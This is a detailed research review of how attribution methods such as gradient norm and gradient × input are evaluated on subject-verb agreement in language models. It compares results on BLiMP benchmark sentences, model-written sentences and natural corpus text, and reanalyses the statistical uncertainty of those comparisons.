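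They also report that neither verb form was ever the most probable next word in the nonsense sentences. The networks gave the highest probability to some common, plausible word, but they usually gave the correct form a higher probability than the incorrect one. A model can therefore give a word a very low probability and still get its agreement right.

Lasri, Lenci and Poibeau (2022), in *Does BERT really agree?*, found a sharper drop in subject-verb agreement accuracy in BERT, which predicts a hidden word from the words on both sides. BERT handled simple nonsense such as "The window fails" almost as well as sensible sentences. But when a noun that differed in number from the subject came between the subject and the verb, as in "The gift in the origins reflects", accuracy fell close to the chance level of 50%, although BERT coped well with the same structures in sensible sentences. Replacing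 a single word reduced accuracy most when that word was close to the verb, even if it belonged to a separate clause and had no bearing on agreement. Lasri and colleagues suggest that BERT partly relied on memorised word sequences.

However, two of the nine nonsense sentences they print as samples contain agreement errors. "The bombings that the tune picks flows" is presented as correct but should end in "flow", and "The decrees the cage examine happen" should have "examines". If such errors are common in the full set, BERT's true accuracy on these two structures may be higher than reported. The errors would not explain the drop on structures such as "The gift in the origins reflects", where the printed sample is correct.

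This result matters for BLiMP because its distractor sentences also combine implausible meaning with an intervening noun of the wrong number. But BERT is much older and smaller than the models Serrano tested. More recent evidence comes from Studdiford and Misra (2026), in *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence*. They taught invented nouns to two versions of Qwen3-VL, which accepts both text and images. The training changed only the embeddings of the new nouns. In one condition, only pictures showed whether a noun was singular or plural.

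Both versions then chose the correct verb more often than chance, even with three distractors, but less often than with real nouns. Accuracy fell as the number of distractors grew. Studdiford and Misra also used four methods to locate the model's agreement mechanism before it learned the new nouns, and what they found played a similar role for the new nouns as for real ones. An unfamiliar word can therefore lower a model's accuracy without making it use a different mechanism. However, a new noun among ordinary words is a milder disturbance than a sentence of random words.

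*Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) provides evidence that meaning does affect how models process structure. It examines structural priming, the tendency of a model to assign a higher probability to a sentence when the previous sentence has the same structure. When the first sentence was nonsense, such as "the iron threw the hero to the chocolate", the effect weakened for two of the four constructions tested and reversed for the other two.

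A model that relies on familiar word combinations may still have learned the rule for subject-verb agreement. *Collocational bootstrapping* (2026) varied how predictably subjects and verbs were paired in a network's training text. Networks trained on predictable pairings approached 100% accuracy when the distractor nouns differed from the subject in number, while those trained on unpredictable pairings did poorly. Familiar pairings may help a network discover which noun the verb agrees with.

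None of these studies measured attributions. A model's accuracy can fall while it still relies mainly on the subject, or stay high while it switches to other cues. The studies make it plausible that BLiMP's odd meanings could affect a test of attribution methods, but only running the methods on both kinds of sentence can show whether they do.

### Having the model write the sentences

Serrano gave each model two prompts that included the same two sample sentences, one of which was "The girl who babysits the children doesn't like when they misbehave". One prompt asked for a sentence in which a mistake in subject-verb agreement would be likely, and the other asked for a sentence similar in structure to the samples.

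She then read the output and kept sentences that were grammatical and contained a distractor. This manual check is necessary because models do not reliably follow such instructions. In one stretch of output, Mistral wrote about a teacher who grades exams, a CEO who manages a corporation and a captain who commands a submarine. Only the sentence about the teacher has a distractor, because the plural "exams" comes between the singular subject and the main verb.

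Keeping only grammatical sentences rules out cases where the model wrote the wrong verb, but leaves a sample of the model's successes. A researcher who wants to know why a model makes agreement errors would learn little from that sample about which explanation method to use.

Serrano was the only annotator, so borderline cases depended on her judgement. For example, Llama 2 generated "the kimono worn by the geisha have become one of the national symbols". "Kimono" can be singular or plural, so nothing before the verb determines whether it should be "has" or "have". One annotator might discard the sentence, while another might mark "kimono" as evidence because it is the subject.

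Written rules would make such decisions more consistent. *RuBLiMP* (2024), a Russian benchmark, instructs its annotators to reject a pair that is implausible or does not isolate the intended grammatical feature. *LongTail-Swap* (2025) uses a language model to write sentences with rare words, and keeps only items that a language model can solve. This saves human work but removes sentences that are hard for the filtering model.

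Each of Serrano's sets has at least 100 sentences, and no prefix occurs twice in a set, so an opening that the model generates often counts only once. Near-copies can still occur. The sentences about the teacher, the CEO and the captain all follow the pattern of the one about the girl who babysits the children, and 100 sentences built on a few patterns provide fewer than 100 independent tests.

Serrano checked for memorised text by searching the web for exact copies of 20 sentences from each set, and found none. That makes large-scale copying unlikely but does not rule out a few copied sentences. If ten sentences in a set of 100 had copies online, a random sample of 20 would miss all ten about one time in ten. An exact search would also miss a sentence that the model had memorised and slightly changed.

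Finally, she removed the prompt before measuring perplexity and running the attribution methods. With the prompt in place, the model might have taken the verb form from the sample sentences, and the marked evidence would have been incomplete. But without the prompt, the model processes the sentence in a different context from the one in which it was generated, and may no longer score the original verb above the foil. The precaution of dropping such sentences would therefore be useful here too.

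These sentences differ from BLiMP's in more than plausibility. Their prefixes are longer, their structures are different, and a person instead of a program marked the evidence. A stricter comparison would replace the content words in the model's own sentences with random words of the same grammatical form, as Gulordava and colleagues did with corpus sentences. This would preserve the structure, and also the positions of the evidence if the annotator checked the new words for extra cues to number.

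### Model-written or human-written text

Vamvas and Sennrich (2021), in *On the Limits of Minimal Pairs in Contrastive Evaluation*, argue for testing models on text like their own output. They studied systems that translate English into German. Researchers often test such systems on pairs of translations, one correct and one with an error, and take a higher score for the faulty translation as a sign that the system tends to make that error.

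To see how reliable this inference is, Vamvas and Sennrich tested errors that the systems almost never make, such as using the genitive after prepositions that require the dative. They tested a large model and a smaller one trained on the large model's translations. The small model preferred the wrong genitive in 8.8% of pairs based on human translations, but in only 0.4% of pairs based on machine translations. For subject-verb agreement, a more realistic source of errors, the figures were 8.6% and 2.1%.

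They attribute the difference to the gap between the test text and what the system would write. They measure this gap as the average log-probability per token of the system's own best translation minus that of the preferred sentence in the test pair. On the agreement pairs, the small model's gap was 2.6 with human translations and 0.7 with machine translations. The large model's gap was 1.2 with human translations and 0.3 with machine translations.

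Human text can be far from a model's output and still read naturally. For a sentence about a committee that wanted to vote on an appointment, one system chose the words "Ausschuss" and "Ernennung", while the human translator chose "Gremium" and "Personalie". Both versions are fluent German, but the system's has an average log-probability of −0.09 (a perplexity of 1.1) and the human's has −3.61 (a perplexity of 37).

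This is strong evidence that the choice of text can distort conclusions about what a model will write. It is weaker evidence about attribution, because the tests measured which sentence a system preferred, not which input tokens it used. Vamvas and Sennrich still see a use for human-written and nonsensical sentences, such as those in BLiMP, which can show how robust a model is when the input is improbable.

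The right text for testing attribution methods therefore depends on what the researcher wants to explain. Model-written sentences suit a study of a chatbot's own answers. Sentences from contracts would be closer to the intended use in a study of how a model processes contracts, even if their perplexity is higher.

Model-written text also tends to avoid difficult constructions. The set of agreement pairs shrank from 31,978 to 6,701 when Vamvas and Sennrich switched to machine translations, partly because they dropped translations they could not check automatically. They accept this bias because they want to predict what a system will write. Serrano reduces the problem by prompting models for distractors, but her sets therefore contain what the models write on request, which may differ from what they usually write.

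Sentences from natural corpora avoid both nonsense and the patterns peculiar to one model's output, and a researcher can use the same sentences for every model. But suitable sentences are hard to find. Gulordava and colleagues required at least three words between the two agreeing words, among other conditions, and so had only 41 English sentences. Jumelet, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025), in *MultiBLiMP 1.0*, built sentence pairs in many languages from annotated corpora and a database of word forms. They name the size, diversity and annotation quality of these resources as limits, and they could only spot-check the pairs by hand in some of the languages.

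The other risk is that the model has memorised the test text. Lasri and colleagues report that BERT often did better on Wikipedia sentences from its training data than on sensible sentences it had not seen. A researcher could largely avoid this by using text published after the model's developers finished collecting its training data. This would still be the kind of text people ordinarily write, but someone would have to search it for sentences with distractors and mark the evidence in them.

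## The same methods tested on benchmark sentences and on the model's own sentences

Serrano tested whether the oddness of BLiMP's sentences distorts the choice of attribution method by changing the sentences while keeping the models, methods and grammatical rule the same. She tested contrastive gradient norm and contrastive gradient × input on BLiMP's distractor sentences, and then on each model's own agreement sentences, which had much lower perplexity. If the oddness matters, the better method should differ between the two tests for at least some models.

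Llama 2, Mistral and OLMo, each with about 7 billion parameters, were roughly the largest models for which she could compute gradients on her four graphics cards, which had 48 GB of memory each.

### The scores on both kinds of sentence

The table gives the average fraction of the prefix that a researcher must check to reach an evidence token (lower is better).

| Model | Sentences | Gradient × input | Gradient norm | Random order |
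|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | BLiMP | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.53 |
| Llama 2 | Its own | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.44 |
| Mistral | BLiMP | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| Mistral | Its own | 0.41 | 0.21 | 0.45 |
| OLMo | BLiMP | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| OLMo | Its own | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.41 |

On BLiMP, gradient norm clearly beat a random order for Llama 2 and Mistral. It needed 2.63 tokens for Llama 2 and 2.20 for Mistral, compared with 3.85 and 3.67 for a random order. Gradient × input did about as well as chance for all three models. For OLMo, neither method was convincingly better than chance, which Serrano takes as a sign that gradients are a poor guide to how OLMo processes its input.

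She calls the results on the models' own sentences very similar, although gradient norm is now slightly worse than chance for OLMo, and gradient × input is now slightly better than chance for Llama 2 and Mistral but not for OLMo. Her advice is the same for both kinds of sentence, which is to use gradient norm for Llama 2 and Mistral and neither method for OLMo. She found no evidence that an out-of-distribution test set leads to a different choice, and concludes that using one is "possibly fine". She leaves open whether the same would hold for other models or other grammatical phenomena.

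### Dividing by the baseline

The random baseline is lower on the models' own sentences, so the table below shows each of Serrano's scores divided by the random score in the same row. These ratios are not in the chapter. A ratio of 1 is chance level, and lower is better.

| Model | Gradient × input, BLiMP | Gradient norm, BLiMP | Gradient × input, own sentences | Gradient norm, own sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
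| Llama 2 | 1.02 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| Mistral | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.91 | 0.47 |
| OLMo | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.05 | 1.27 |

For Mistral, gradient norm leads by a wide margin on both kinds of sentence. For Llama 2, the lead nearly disappears because gradient norm gets worse relative to chance while gradient × input gets much better. For OLMo, the order reverses.

Neither rounding nor prefix length explains this pattern. Serrano also reports the average number of tokens checked, and ratios based on those counts differ from the ones in the table by at most 0.03. Longer prefixes do make lower scores possible. Llama 2's prefixes average about 7 tokens on BLiMP and 10 in its own sentences, so a perfect method would score roughly 0.14 and 0.10, respectively. But the pattern remains after accounting for this. On BLiMP, gradient norm covers 46% of the distance from chance to a perfect score, and gradient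 × input covers none of it. On Llama 2's own sentences, they cover 29% and 26%, respectively.

A researcher who tested Llama 2 only on BLiMP would therefore reject gradient × input as useless, but would have almost no reason to prefer either method after testing only on Llama 2's own sentences. Serrano's wording obscures how close the two methods are on these sentences. She describes gradient norm's score of 0.34 as moderate and gradient × input's score of 0.35 as slightly better than random.

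OLMo's ratio of 1.27, "slightly worse than random", probably means that its choice of verb form was often more sensitive to unmarked tokens than to marked ones. The averages do not show which unmarked tokens these were. The distractor nouns are an obvious candidate, and a breakdown of which token came first in each ranking would show whether they were responsible.

The two kinds of sentence also differ in length, structure and annotation, so the odd meaning of BLiMP's sentences may not have caused these changes. But if a test is meant to choose a method for ordinary text, a change in the ranking is a problem whichever difference caused it.

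### How the ranking can move while the recommendation stays

For OLMo, the two methods' ranking reversed, but neither clearly beat a random order on either set, so the recommendation was still to use neither. For Llama 2, gradient norm still led, but its lead shrank from 0.19 of the prefix to 0.01.

The conclusion therefore depends on what counts as clearly beating chance, and Serrano does not set a numerical threshold. The table below applies three possible thresholds to the ratios. Each cell gives the recommendation on BLiMP, followed by the one on the model's own sentences.

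| A method must have a ratio below | Llama 2 | Mistral | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | gradient norm, gradient norm | gradient norm, gradient norm | gradient norm, **neither** |
| 0.90 | gradient norm, gradient norm | gradient norm, gradient norm | neither, neither |
| 0.75 | gradient norm, **neither** | gradient norm, gradient norm | neither, neither |

The recommendations are the same on both kinds of sentence for any threshold from 0.78 to 0.92. Serrano's conclusion therefore holds if a researcher requires a method to beat chance by a margin between 8% and 22%, which is a sensible range. It fails if the researcher accepts any improvement over chance or requires 25%.

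It also matters whether the researcher wants a single best method or a list of acceptable ones. With a threshold of 0.90, only gradient norm is acceptable for Llama 2 on BLiMP, but both gradient norm and gradient × input are acceptable on the model's own sentences. A researcher deciding whether to trust existing gradient × input explanations would get opposite answers from the two tests.

Someone who needs only one method would lose nothing by using the BLiMP results to choose it for ordinary sentences with Llama 2 and Mistral, because gradient norm is still the better of the two. With OLMo, someone who chose gradient norm for its small lead on BLiMP would have to check 0.52 of the prefix in OLMo's own sentences, compared with 0.41 in a random order. Serrano's rule prevents this mistake by requiring a clear margin over chance, which is a good argument for the rule even though it also makes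 the results look more stable than they are.

### What 100 sentences can resolve

A different sample of 100 or so model-written sentences would have produced somewhat different scores. The chapter gives no intervals to show how different, and Serrano's CV of July 2025 lists no separate paper from it that might supply them. According to *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for comparing evaluation results, the literature has mostly reported scores without error bars. Some tests of attribution methods do include them. *Playing the network backward* (2026), for example, compares methods on 565 images and gives 95% intervals, such as 0.322 to 0.402 for the plain gradient's score of 0.361 on one measure.

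Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formulas needed for a rough calculation. He treats the items in a test as a random sample from a much larger collection, and he advises analysts who compare two models on the same items to work with the difference on each item. The same applies to two attribution methods. Some sentences are hard for both, and taking the difference removes that shared difficulty. If $\bar d$ is the average difference between the methods' scores, $s_d$ is the standard deviation of the differences and $n$ is the number of sentences, the 95% interval is

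$$\bar d \pm 1.96 \times \frac{s_d}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Serrano does not report $s_d$, so any calculation has to assume a value, and 0.3 is a reasonable one. In a seven-token prefix with one evidence token, a random order is equally likely to put that token at any rank, which gives the fraction checked a standard deviation of 0.29. If both methods' scores vary that much and have a correlation of 0.5, their difference has a standard deviation of 0.29 too. Miller's own example, with scores spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the same correlation, leads to almost the same figure. (He gives the variance as 1/9, which would make the standard deviation 0.33, but his assumptions imply 1/12.)

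With 100 sentences and a standard deviation of 0.3, the interval is about ±0.06. On the models' own sentences, this has different consequences for each model:

- For Mistral, gradient norm leads by 0.20, with an interval from 0.14 to 0.26. Its lead is secure.
- For Llama 2, it leads by 0.01, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.07. Either method could be the better one.
- For OLMo, it trails by 0.09, with an interval from 0.03 to 0.15. Gradient × input is probably ahead, although neither method beats chance.

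To plan a test, one also needs to know how many sentences it takes to detect a gap of a given size. For an 80% chance of detecting a true gap $\delta$ at the usual 5% significance level, the number is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\, s_d^2}{\delta^2}$$

For a gap of 0.05, this comes to about 280 sentences. With only 100, the chance of detecting such a gap is a little under 40%. The number of sentences needed depends heavily on the assumed standard deviation. It would be about 125 if the standard deviation were 0.2 and about 500 if it were 0.4.

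A small sample can leave an experiment with little chance of detecting a true effect. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) points out that when such an experiment does produce a significant result, the result is more likely to exaggerate the effect or get its direction wrong. OLMo's gap of 0.09 may therefore be smaller in a larger sample.

The same arithmetic can show whether gradient norm's lead really changed from one kind of sentence to the other. The leads below are differences between the ratios, which makes the two sets comparable. The intervals assume that the BLiMP test used 1,000 sentences, the size of one BLiMP set.

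| Model | Lead of gradient norm on BLiMP | Lead on own sentences | Change, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.36 | 0.02 | −0.34 ± 0.14 |
| Mistral | 0.34 | 0.44 | +0.10 ± 0.14 |
| OLMo | 0.07 | −0.22 | −0.29 ± 0.15 |

A hundred sentences are too few to detect small changes, but on these assumptions, the changes for Llama 2 and OLMo are too large to be sampling error. Serrano's results therefore suggest that the gap between the methods can depend on the sentences used.

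But the intervals are probably too narrow, because the formula treats each sentence as an independent draw, and some of the model-written sentences follow the same pattern. Miller found that allowing for related questions roughly tripled the standard error on one reading-comprehension test and barely changed it on another. If the standard error on the models' own sentences were twice as large as assumed, the change for Llama 2 would still be clear, but the change for OLMo would be borderline.

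The formula also assumes that the average is approximately normally distributed, which is less accurate for small samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated tests with 100 yes-or-no questions and found that 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time (*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*). The fraction of a prefix is not a yes-or-no score, so this figure may not apply exactly. Correcting for an error of that size would widen the intervals by about a tenth, which matters much less than related sentences or a wrong guess about the standard deviation.

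Significance tests could also replace the vague requirement that a method "clearly" beat chance. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) uses a paired test to check whether each method scores better than randomly assigned values. Such a test would probably change the recommendation for OLMo. On 1,000 BLiMP sentences, gradient norm's advantage of 0.04 over chance would have an interval of about ±0.02, so it would count as significant, but gradient norm does worse than chance on OLMo's own sentences. With enough sentences, even a useless advantage becomes significant. The image study therefore also reports the size of each significant difference. A researcher choosing a method should decide in advance how large an advantage is worth having.

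### No change found and no change

Serrano says in discussing her results that she found no evidence of a different conclusion. In her closing remarks, she says her experiments support the view that the choice of method does not change. The second claim is stronger and would need a different kind of evidence.

*Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) and *Saying 'no' with confidence* (Halsey, 2025) both warn against treating a failure to find an effect as proof that there is none. One remedy they describe is an equivalence test. The researcher decides beforehand how large a change would have to be to matter, then tests whether the data rule out a change that large in either direction. At the usual 5% level, they do if the 90% confidence interval for the change lies entirely within the chosen limits.

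Mistral is the model for which "no change" looks most plausible. Its 90% interval for the change in gradient norm's lead runs from about −0.01 to 0.22. Even here, the data would not establish equivalence if the researcher had set 0.10 as the largest unimportant change. That limit would have to be above 0.22, which is half of gradient norm's lead on Mistral's own sentences. If there were truly no change, an 80% chance of establishing equivalence within 0.10 would take about 380 model-written sentences, even with a perfectly precise BLiMP score.

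Serrano's claim is about recommendations, which can stay the same even if the scores change, but a recommendation based on a small sample is also uncertain. The recommendation for Llama 2 stayed the same in her experiment. However, if gradient norm's true lead on sentences like Llama 2's own is 0.01, as in her sample, it would come out ahead in only about 63% of new samples of 100. The recommendation would then switch to gradient × input in roughly one repetition out of three, provided that method still clearly beat chance.

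Statisticians have long warned against drawing conclusions from verdicts, such as "significant", instead of from the underlying numbers. The blog post *the difference* (2005) describes a common error in which researchers find one effect significant and another not, then try to explain the contrast without testing whether the two effects differ. The reverse error is to assume that two effects are the same because they got the same verdict. A later post, *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019), shows how unstable verdicts can be. Most people would dismiss a p-value of 0.2 and consider 0.005 strong evidence. Yet if two identical experiments produced these values, their estimates would differ by only about 1.1 times the standard error of the difference, which could easily happen by chance.

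A better design would measure how often the recommendation changes when the kind of sentence stays the same. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does something similar in a study of changes in model behaviour. It compares two samples from the same model, where there is no true difference, and sets its equivalence limits in advance. For attribution methods, a researcher could repeatedly draw two sets of 100 BLiMP sentences and count how often they lead to different recommendations. If that happened about as often as it does between BLiMP and the model's own sentences, there would be no reason to attribute the difference to the kind of sentence. This test would need the sentence-level scores from the experiment but no new annotation.

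### Only two methods, and both use gradients

Comparing only two methods leaves little room for a change to show up, because they can appear in only two orders and the recommendation can only be one method, the other, or neither. By contrast, *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (2024) compares eight methods for explaining image classifiers, which gives 28 pairs that could change places. It finds that rankings can differ between models, datasets and ways of testing.

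Comparing more methods would also produce more meaningless changes in the ranking. In *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2025), another study of images, some methods ranked next to each other did not differ significantly. If two such methods swap places on a new test set, the swap may be noise. An experiment with more methods would therefore also need more sentences.

Both methods also depend on the gradient, so if the gradient is a poor indicator of what a model relies on, both will fail on any kind of sentence and the recommendation will remain "neither". This may have happened with OLMo. If so, the unchanged recommendation for OLMo is only weak evidence that the choice of text does not matter.

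Serrano acknowledges that gradient norm and gradient × input are related, but she treats them as distinct because earlier work found that they often disagree. The paper she cites for this, *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017), analyses gradient × input and three other methods, but not gradient norm. Her own results are better evidence. For Mistral, gradient × input checks about twice as much of the prefix as gradient norm on the same sentences, so the two must often rank the tokens differently.

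Serrano could have tested erasure as a third method, since it meets her condition that the number of runs through the model grow no faster than the length of the input. Yin and Neubig included it when they tested GPT-2 on one of BLiMP's distractor sets. Contrastive erasure ranked an average of 1.7 other tokens ahead of the evidence, compared with 1.1 for each of the contrastive gradient methods and 1.9 for a random order. On that set, a researcher would have had a clear reason to prefer either gradient method to erasure. It is hard to predict whether the same would be true on ordinary sentences. Erasure makes any input unusual, so more natural sentences might help it less than they help the gradient methods. They might help it more if erasure has trouble mainly when a sentence is both odd and missing a token.

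## Other studies that compare constructed, natural and altered text

Serrano changed the sentences while keeping the models and the grammatical rule the same. Other researchers have run attribution methods on more than one kind of text, but usually for another purpose, so more than the text changed. Their results are still useful because they cover more methods, including erasure, and tens of thousands of natural sentences. Most of the models are small and date from before 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to current models. The ranking of the methods is more informative because readers can check whether it stayed the same across kinds of text.

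### Template sentences and natural sentences

Ferrando and colleagues scored five contrastive methods on BLiMP's distractor set and on agreement sentences that Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg published in 2016. The Linzen sentences are natural text, unlike BLiMP's. The methods were gradient norm, gradient × input, erasure and two new ones, Logit and ALTI-Logit.

Each layer of a transformer adds to a running total, from which the model computes the logit. Both new methods use this to calculate how much of the logit came through each position in the prefix. The Logit method credits that amount to the token at that position. In later layers, however, the vector at one position mixes information from several tokens, so ALTI-Logit divides the amount among those tokens according to their share of the content. In an example from the paper, one position contributes 10 to the logit, and half of its content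 comes from "upon". Another contributes 4, and a quarter of its content comes from "upon". ALTI-Logit therefore credits "upon" with 5 + 1 = 6.

The table gives mean reciprocal ranks, where higher is better. The Linzen columns average the four subsets that the paper reports separately.

| Method | GPT-2 Small, BLiMP | GPT-2 Small, Linzen | GPT-2 XL, BLiMP | GPT-2 XL, Linzen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
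| ALTI-Logit | 0.949 | 0.604 | 0.945 | 0.647 |
| Logit | 0.802 | 0.510 | 0.873 | 0.499 |
| Gradient norm | 0.617 | 0.449 | 0.686 | 0.495 |
| Erasure | 0.557 | 0.410 | 0.576 | 0.427 |
| Gradient × input | 0.363 | 0.295 | 0.477 | 0.329 |
| Random order | 0.488 | 0.283 | 0.510 | 0.289 |

The order of the methods is the same in all four columns. In the separate Linzen subsets, ALTI-Logit always ranks first and gradient × input always ranks last, but the order between them varies. Gradient norm ranks above Logit in three of the eight combinations of model and subset, and erasure ranks above gradient norm in one, by 0.004. Erasure usually ranks below gradient norm on natural sentences too, so its weak result on BLiMP is not specific to odd sentences.

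The choice of text does change the verdict on one method, gradient × input. It scores below chance on BLiMP and slightly above chance on the Linzen average, so a researcher who accepted any method that beat a random order would accept it only when using the Linzen average.

The two kinds of sentence also differ in structure. On average, the evidence is 3.9 tokens from the verb in BLiMP and 8 to 16.4 tokens from it in the four Linzen subsets.

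The Linzen scores have a more serious problem. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) reports that Ferrando and colleagues marked the first subject in each sentence as the evidence, even when it belonged to another verb. In a sentence like "The dog barked because the cats were hungry", this would make "dog" the evidence for "were", and a method that correctly ranked "cats" first would lose points. With corrected labels, ALTI-Logit's mean reciprocal rank for GPT-2 Small rose from about 0.60 to 0.81. The distances above probably come from the same faulty labels, which would make them too long.

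### A corrected set of natural sentences

Arras and colleagues built their own test from a later version of the Linzen data. They kept sentences in which spaCy identified a noun as the subject of the target verb, and discarded invalid and trivial cases, which left 29,000 examples. They scored only examples where the model preferred the correct verb form, a precaution that Serrano does not describe for BLiMP. They acknowledge that spaCy makes mistakes and that real-world text contains misspellings and ungrammatical sentences.

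They did not test the methods on BLiMP. However, both papers use GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 XL and have three methods in common, so the new natural scores can be compared with Ferrando and colleagues' BLiMP scores. The chance level differs between the sets, so the table shows how far each method gets from chance to a perfect score, as a percentage. This is $(s-r)/(1-r)$, where $s$ is the method's mean reciprocal rank and $r$ is that of a random order. Neither paper reports these percentages.

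| Method | GPT-2 Small, BLiMP | GPT-2 Small, natural | GPT-2 XL, BLiMP | GPT-2 XL, natural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | 90% | 70% | 89% | 77% |
| Gradient norm | 25% | 30% | 36% | 29% |
| Gradient × input | −24% | −1% | −7% | 8% |

The three methods again rank in the same order on both kinds of text. ALTI-Logit is the best of the three, and gradient norm is the better of Serrano's two. Gradient × input moves from worse than chance to roughly chance, but that difference would seldom affect the choice of method.

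This is the best indirect support for Serrano's conclusion, because the natural set is large and its labels are much more reliable. The two papers don't match exactly, though, because Arras and colleagues reported the better of two versions of gradient norm and excluded sentences that the model got wrong. Both choices could raise the natural scores a little.

Their results also include newer models and two more methods. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the logit back through the network, dividing it at each layer among the inputs in proportion to their contributions. LRP treats the attention weights, which control how much each position draws on the others, as fixed. A variant, AttnLRP, also passes part of the logit back through the attention weights. The table gives mean reciprocal ranks on the natural sentences for the larger of the two models they tested in each family. They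 did not adapt ALTI-Logit to BERT.

| Method | BERT Large | GPT-2 XL | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | – | 0.852 | 0.557 |
| LRP | 0.521 | 0.754 | 0.622 |
| AttnLRP | 0.580 | 0.658 | 0.764 |
| Gradient norm | 0.551 | 0.546 | 0.311 |
| Gradient × input | 0.249 | 0.408 | 0.413 |
| Random order | 0.149 | 0.360 | 0.326 |

The best method depends on the model family. For Llama 3.2, gradient × input beats chance and gradient norm does not, whereas Serrano recommends gradient norm for Llama 2. This difference does not show that natural text changes the choice, because the models differ too. Running Llama 3.2 on BLiMP would show whether the text or the model explains it.

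The choice of measure can also change which method ranks first on the same text. One of the four measures that Arras and colleagues tried classifies every token with a positive score as marked evidence and counts how many tokens are classified correctly. On this measure, gradient × input comes first for all six models, with scores close to the chance level of 0.5. Gradient norm comes last because its scores are never negative, so practically every token is classified as evidence. Arras and colleagues conclude that the measure rests on a poor assumption. Still, the result shows that two studies with different measures may disagree for reasons unrelated to their text.

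### Natural and constructed tests in one experiment

Ding and Koehn used the same models, methods and measure on natural and constructed text. Their natural test of verb number (singular or plural) has 1,448 cases from the Penn Treebank, an annotated corpus of English, and their constructed test has 6,280 cases from Syneval, a set of template sentences such as "the consultant that loves the parents". Their tests of pronoun gender use 586 natural passages, some of them hundreds of words long, and 1,000 constructed sentences such as "The bride examined the son for injuries because".

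A method passes a case if, among the competing nouns, the one it scores highest matches the form the model chose, even if that form is wrong.

The main results cover three methods that each multiply a gradient by the token's embedding. The simplest is gradient × input. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over 30 copies of the input with random noise added, and Integrated Gradients averages it over 100 steps between a neutral input and the real one. An appendix adds gradient norm. Each cell below gives the share of cases passed on natural text, then the share passed on constructed text. The LSTM and the QRNN are older kinds of network that read a text word by word.

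| Model and test | Gradient × input | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Gradient norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, number | 0.45, 0.30 | 0.78, 0.95 | 0.82, 0.89 | 0.68, 0.64 |
| QRNN, number | 0.46, 0.51 | 0.58, 0.71 | 0.70, 0.80 | 0.63, 0.58 |
| Transformer, number | 0.55, 0.72 | 0.84, 0.90 | 0.73, 0.85 | 0.60, 0.67 |
| LSTM, gender | 0.29, 0.40 | 0.80, 0.98 | 0.59, 0.88 | 0.46, 0.68 |
| QRNN, gender | 0.67, 0.24 | 0.50, 0.79 | 0.74, 0.77 | 0.43, 0.53 |
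| Transformer, gender | 0.67, 0.78 | 0.96, 0.99 | 0.83, 0.81 | 0.51, 0.48 |

In four of the six rows, the three main methods rank in the same order on both kinds of text. In the other two, Integrated Gradients does best on natural text and SmoothGrad does best on constructed text. For the LSTM, both leads are probably too large to be sampling error. For the QRNN, the lead on constructed text is only 0.02, so the two methods may be equally good there.

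The QRNN's gender results also show the largest difference between natural and constructed text, with gradient × input passing 67% of natural cases and 24% of constructed ones. The 67% appears to be a misprint, because combining the figures for correct and incorrect predictions of the pronoun's gender gives 61%. With either figure, gradient × input beats SmoothGrad on natural text, which contradicts Ding and Koehn's statement that SmoothGrad is consistently better.

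Gradient norm and gradient × input, the two methods Serrano compared, also keep their order in four of the six rows. One exception is the row closest to her experiment, in which a transformer chooses the number of a verb. On natural text, gradient norm passes 60% of cases and gradient × input 55%, where chance is about 54%. On constructed text, gradient × input leads by 72% to 67%, where chance is 50%. A researcher would therefore choose gradient norm after the natural test and gradient × input after the constructed one. The order still reverses if we count only the cases where the model chose the correct verb form, with gradient norm leading by 62% to 55% on natural text and trailing by 53% to 79% on constructed text.

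This is the clearest sign in these studies that the choice of test sentences can change which method is recommended. It is weaker evidence that odd meaning is responsible, because the constructed and natural cases also differ in other ways. Ding and Koehn chose the parts of Syneval with the most distracting nouns, and every constructed case has exactly one noun of each kind, while natural ones often have several. The constructed test was also much harder for the transformer, which chose the correct verb form in 59% of the constructed cases and 92% of the natural ones.

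The pass rule also puts gradient norm at a disadvantage, so Ding and Koehn left that method out of their main results. When a distractor pushes the model towards the wrong form, gradient × input gives it a negative score, which helps that method pass, but gradient norm gives it a high score. Stronger distractors increase this disadvantage, so the reversal may be due more to the distractors and the pass rule than to any unnaturalness in the sentences.

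The natural text in Ding and Koehn's study may have been out of distribution, because they trained all their models on Wikipedia articles and took the natural tests from other corpora. They compared natural with constructed sentences but did not measure how probable each was under the models.

### Text with words removed or replaced

Tests that delete a method's highest-ranked words and measure the change in output need no marked evidence, but Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh consider them risky for models that predict the next token, because such a model may be responding to the unfamiliar fragment rather than the loss of the words. They cite Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), who call the resulting explanations "socially misaligned". A user expects to learn which words support a prediction based on the model's training, but the score may reflect how the model happens to respond to strange input.

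Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh therefore replace important words instead of deleting them. They fine-tuned other language models as editors, which fill gaps in a text so that it fits a different label. For a positive film review, the procedure is as follows:

1. An attribution method ranks the words by importance to the model's verdict.
2. The top 10% become gaps, and an editor fills them to make the review negative.
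3. If the verdict does not change, the share of gaps rises by 10 percentage points at a time, up to 50%.

A method scores well if altering a small share of the words is enough to change the model's prediction, because this means the method has found the words the prediction depends on.

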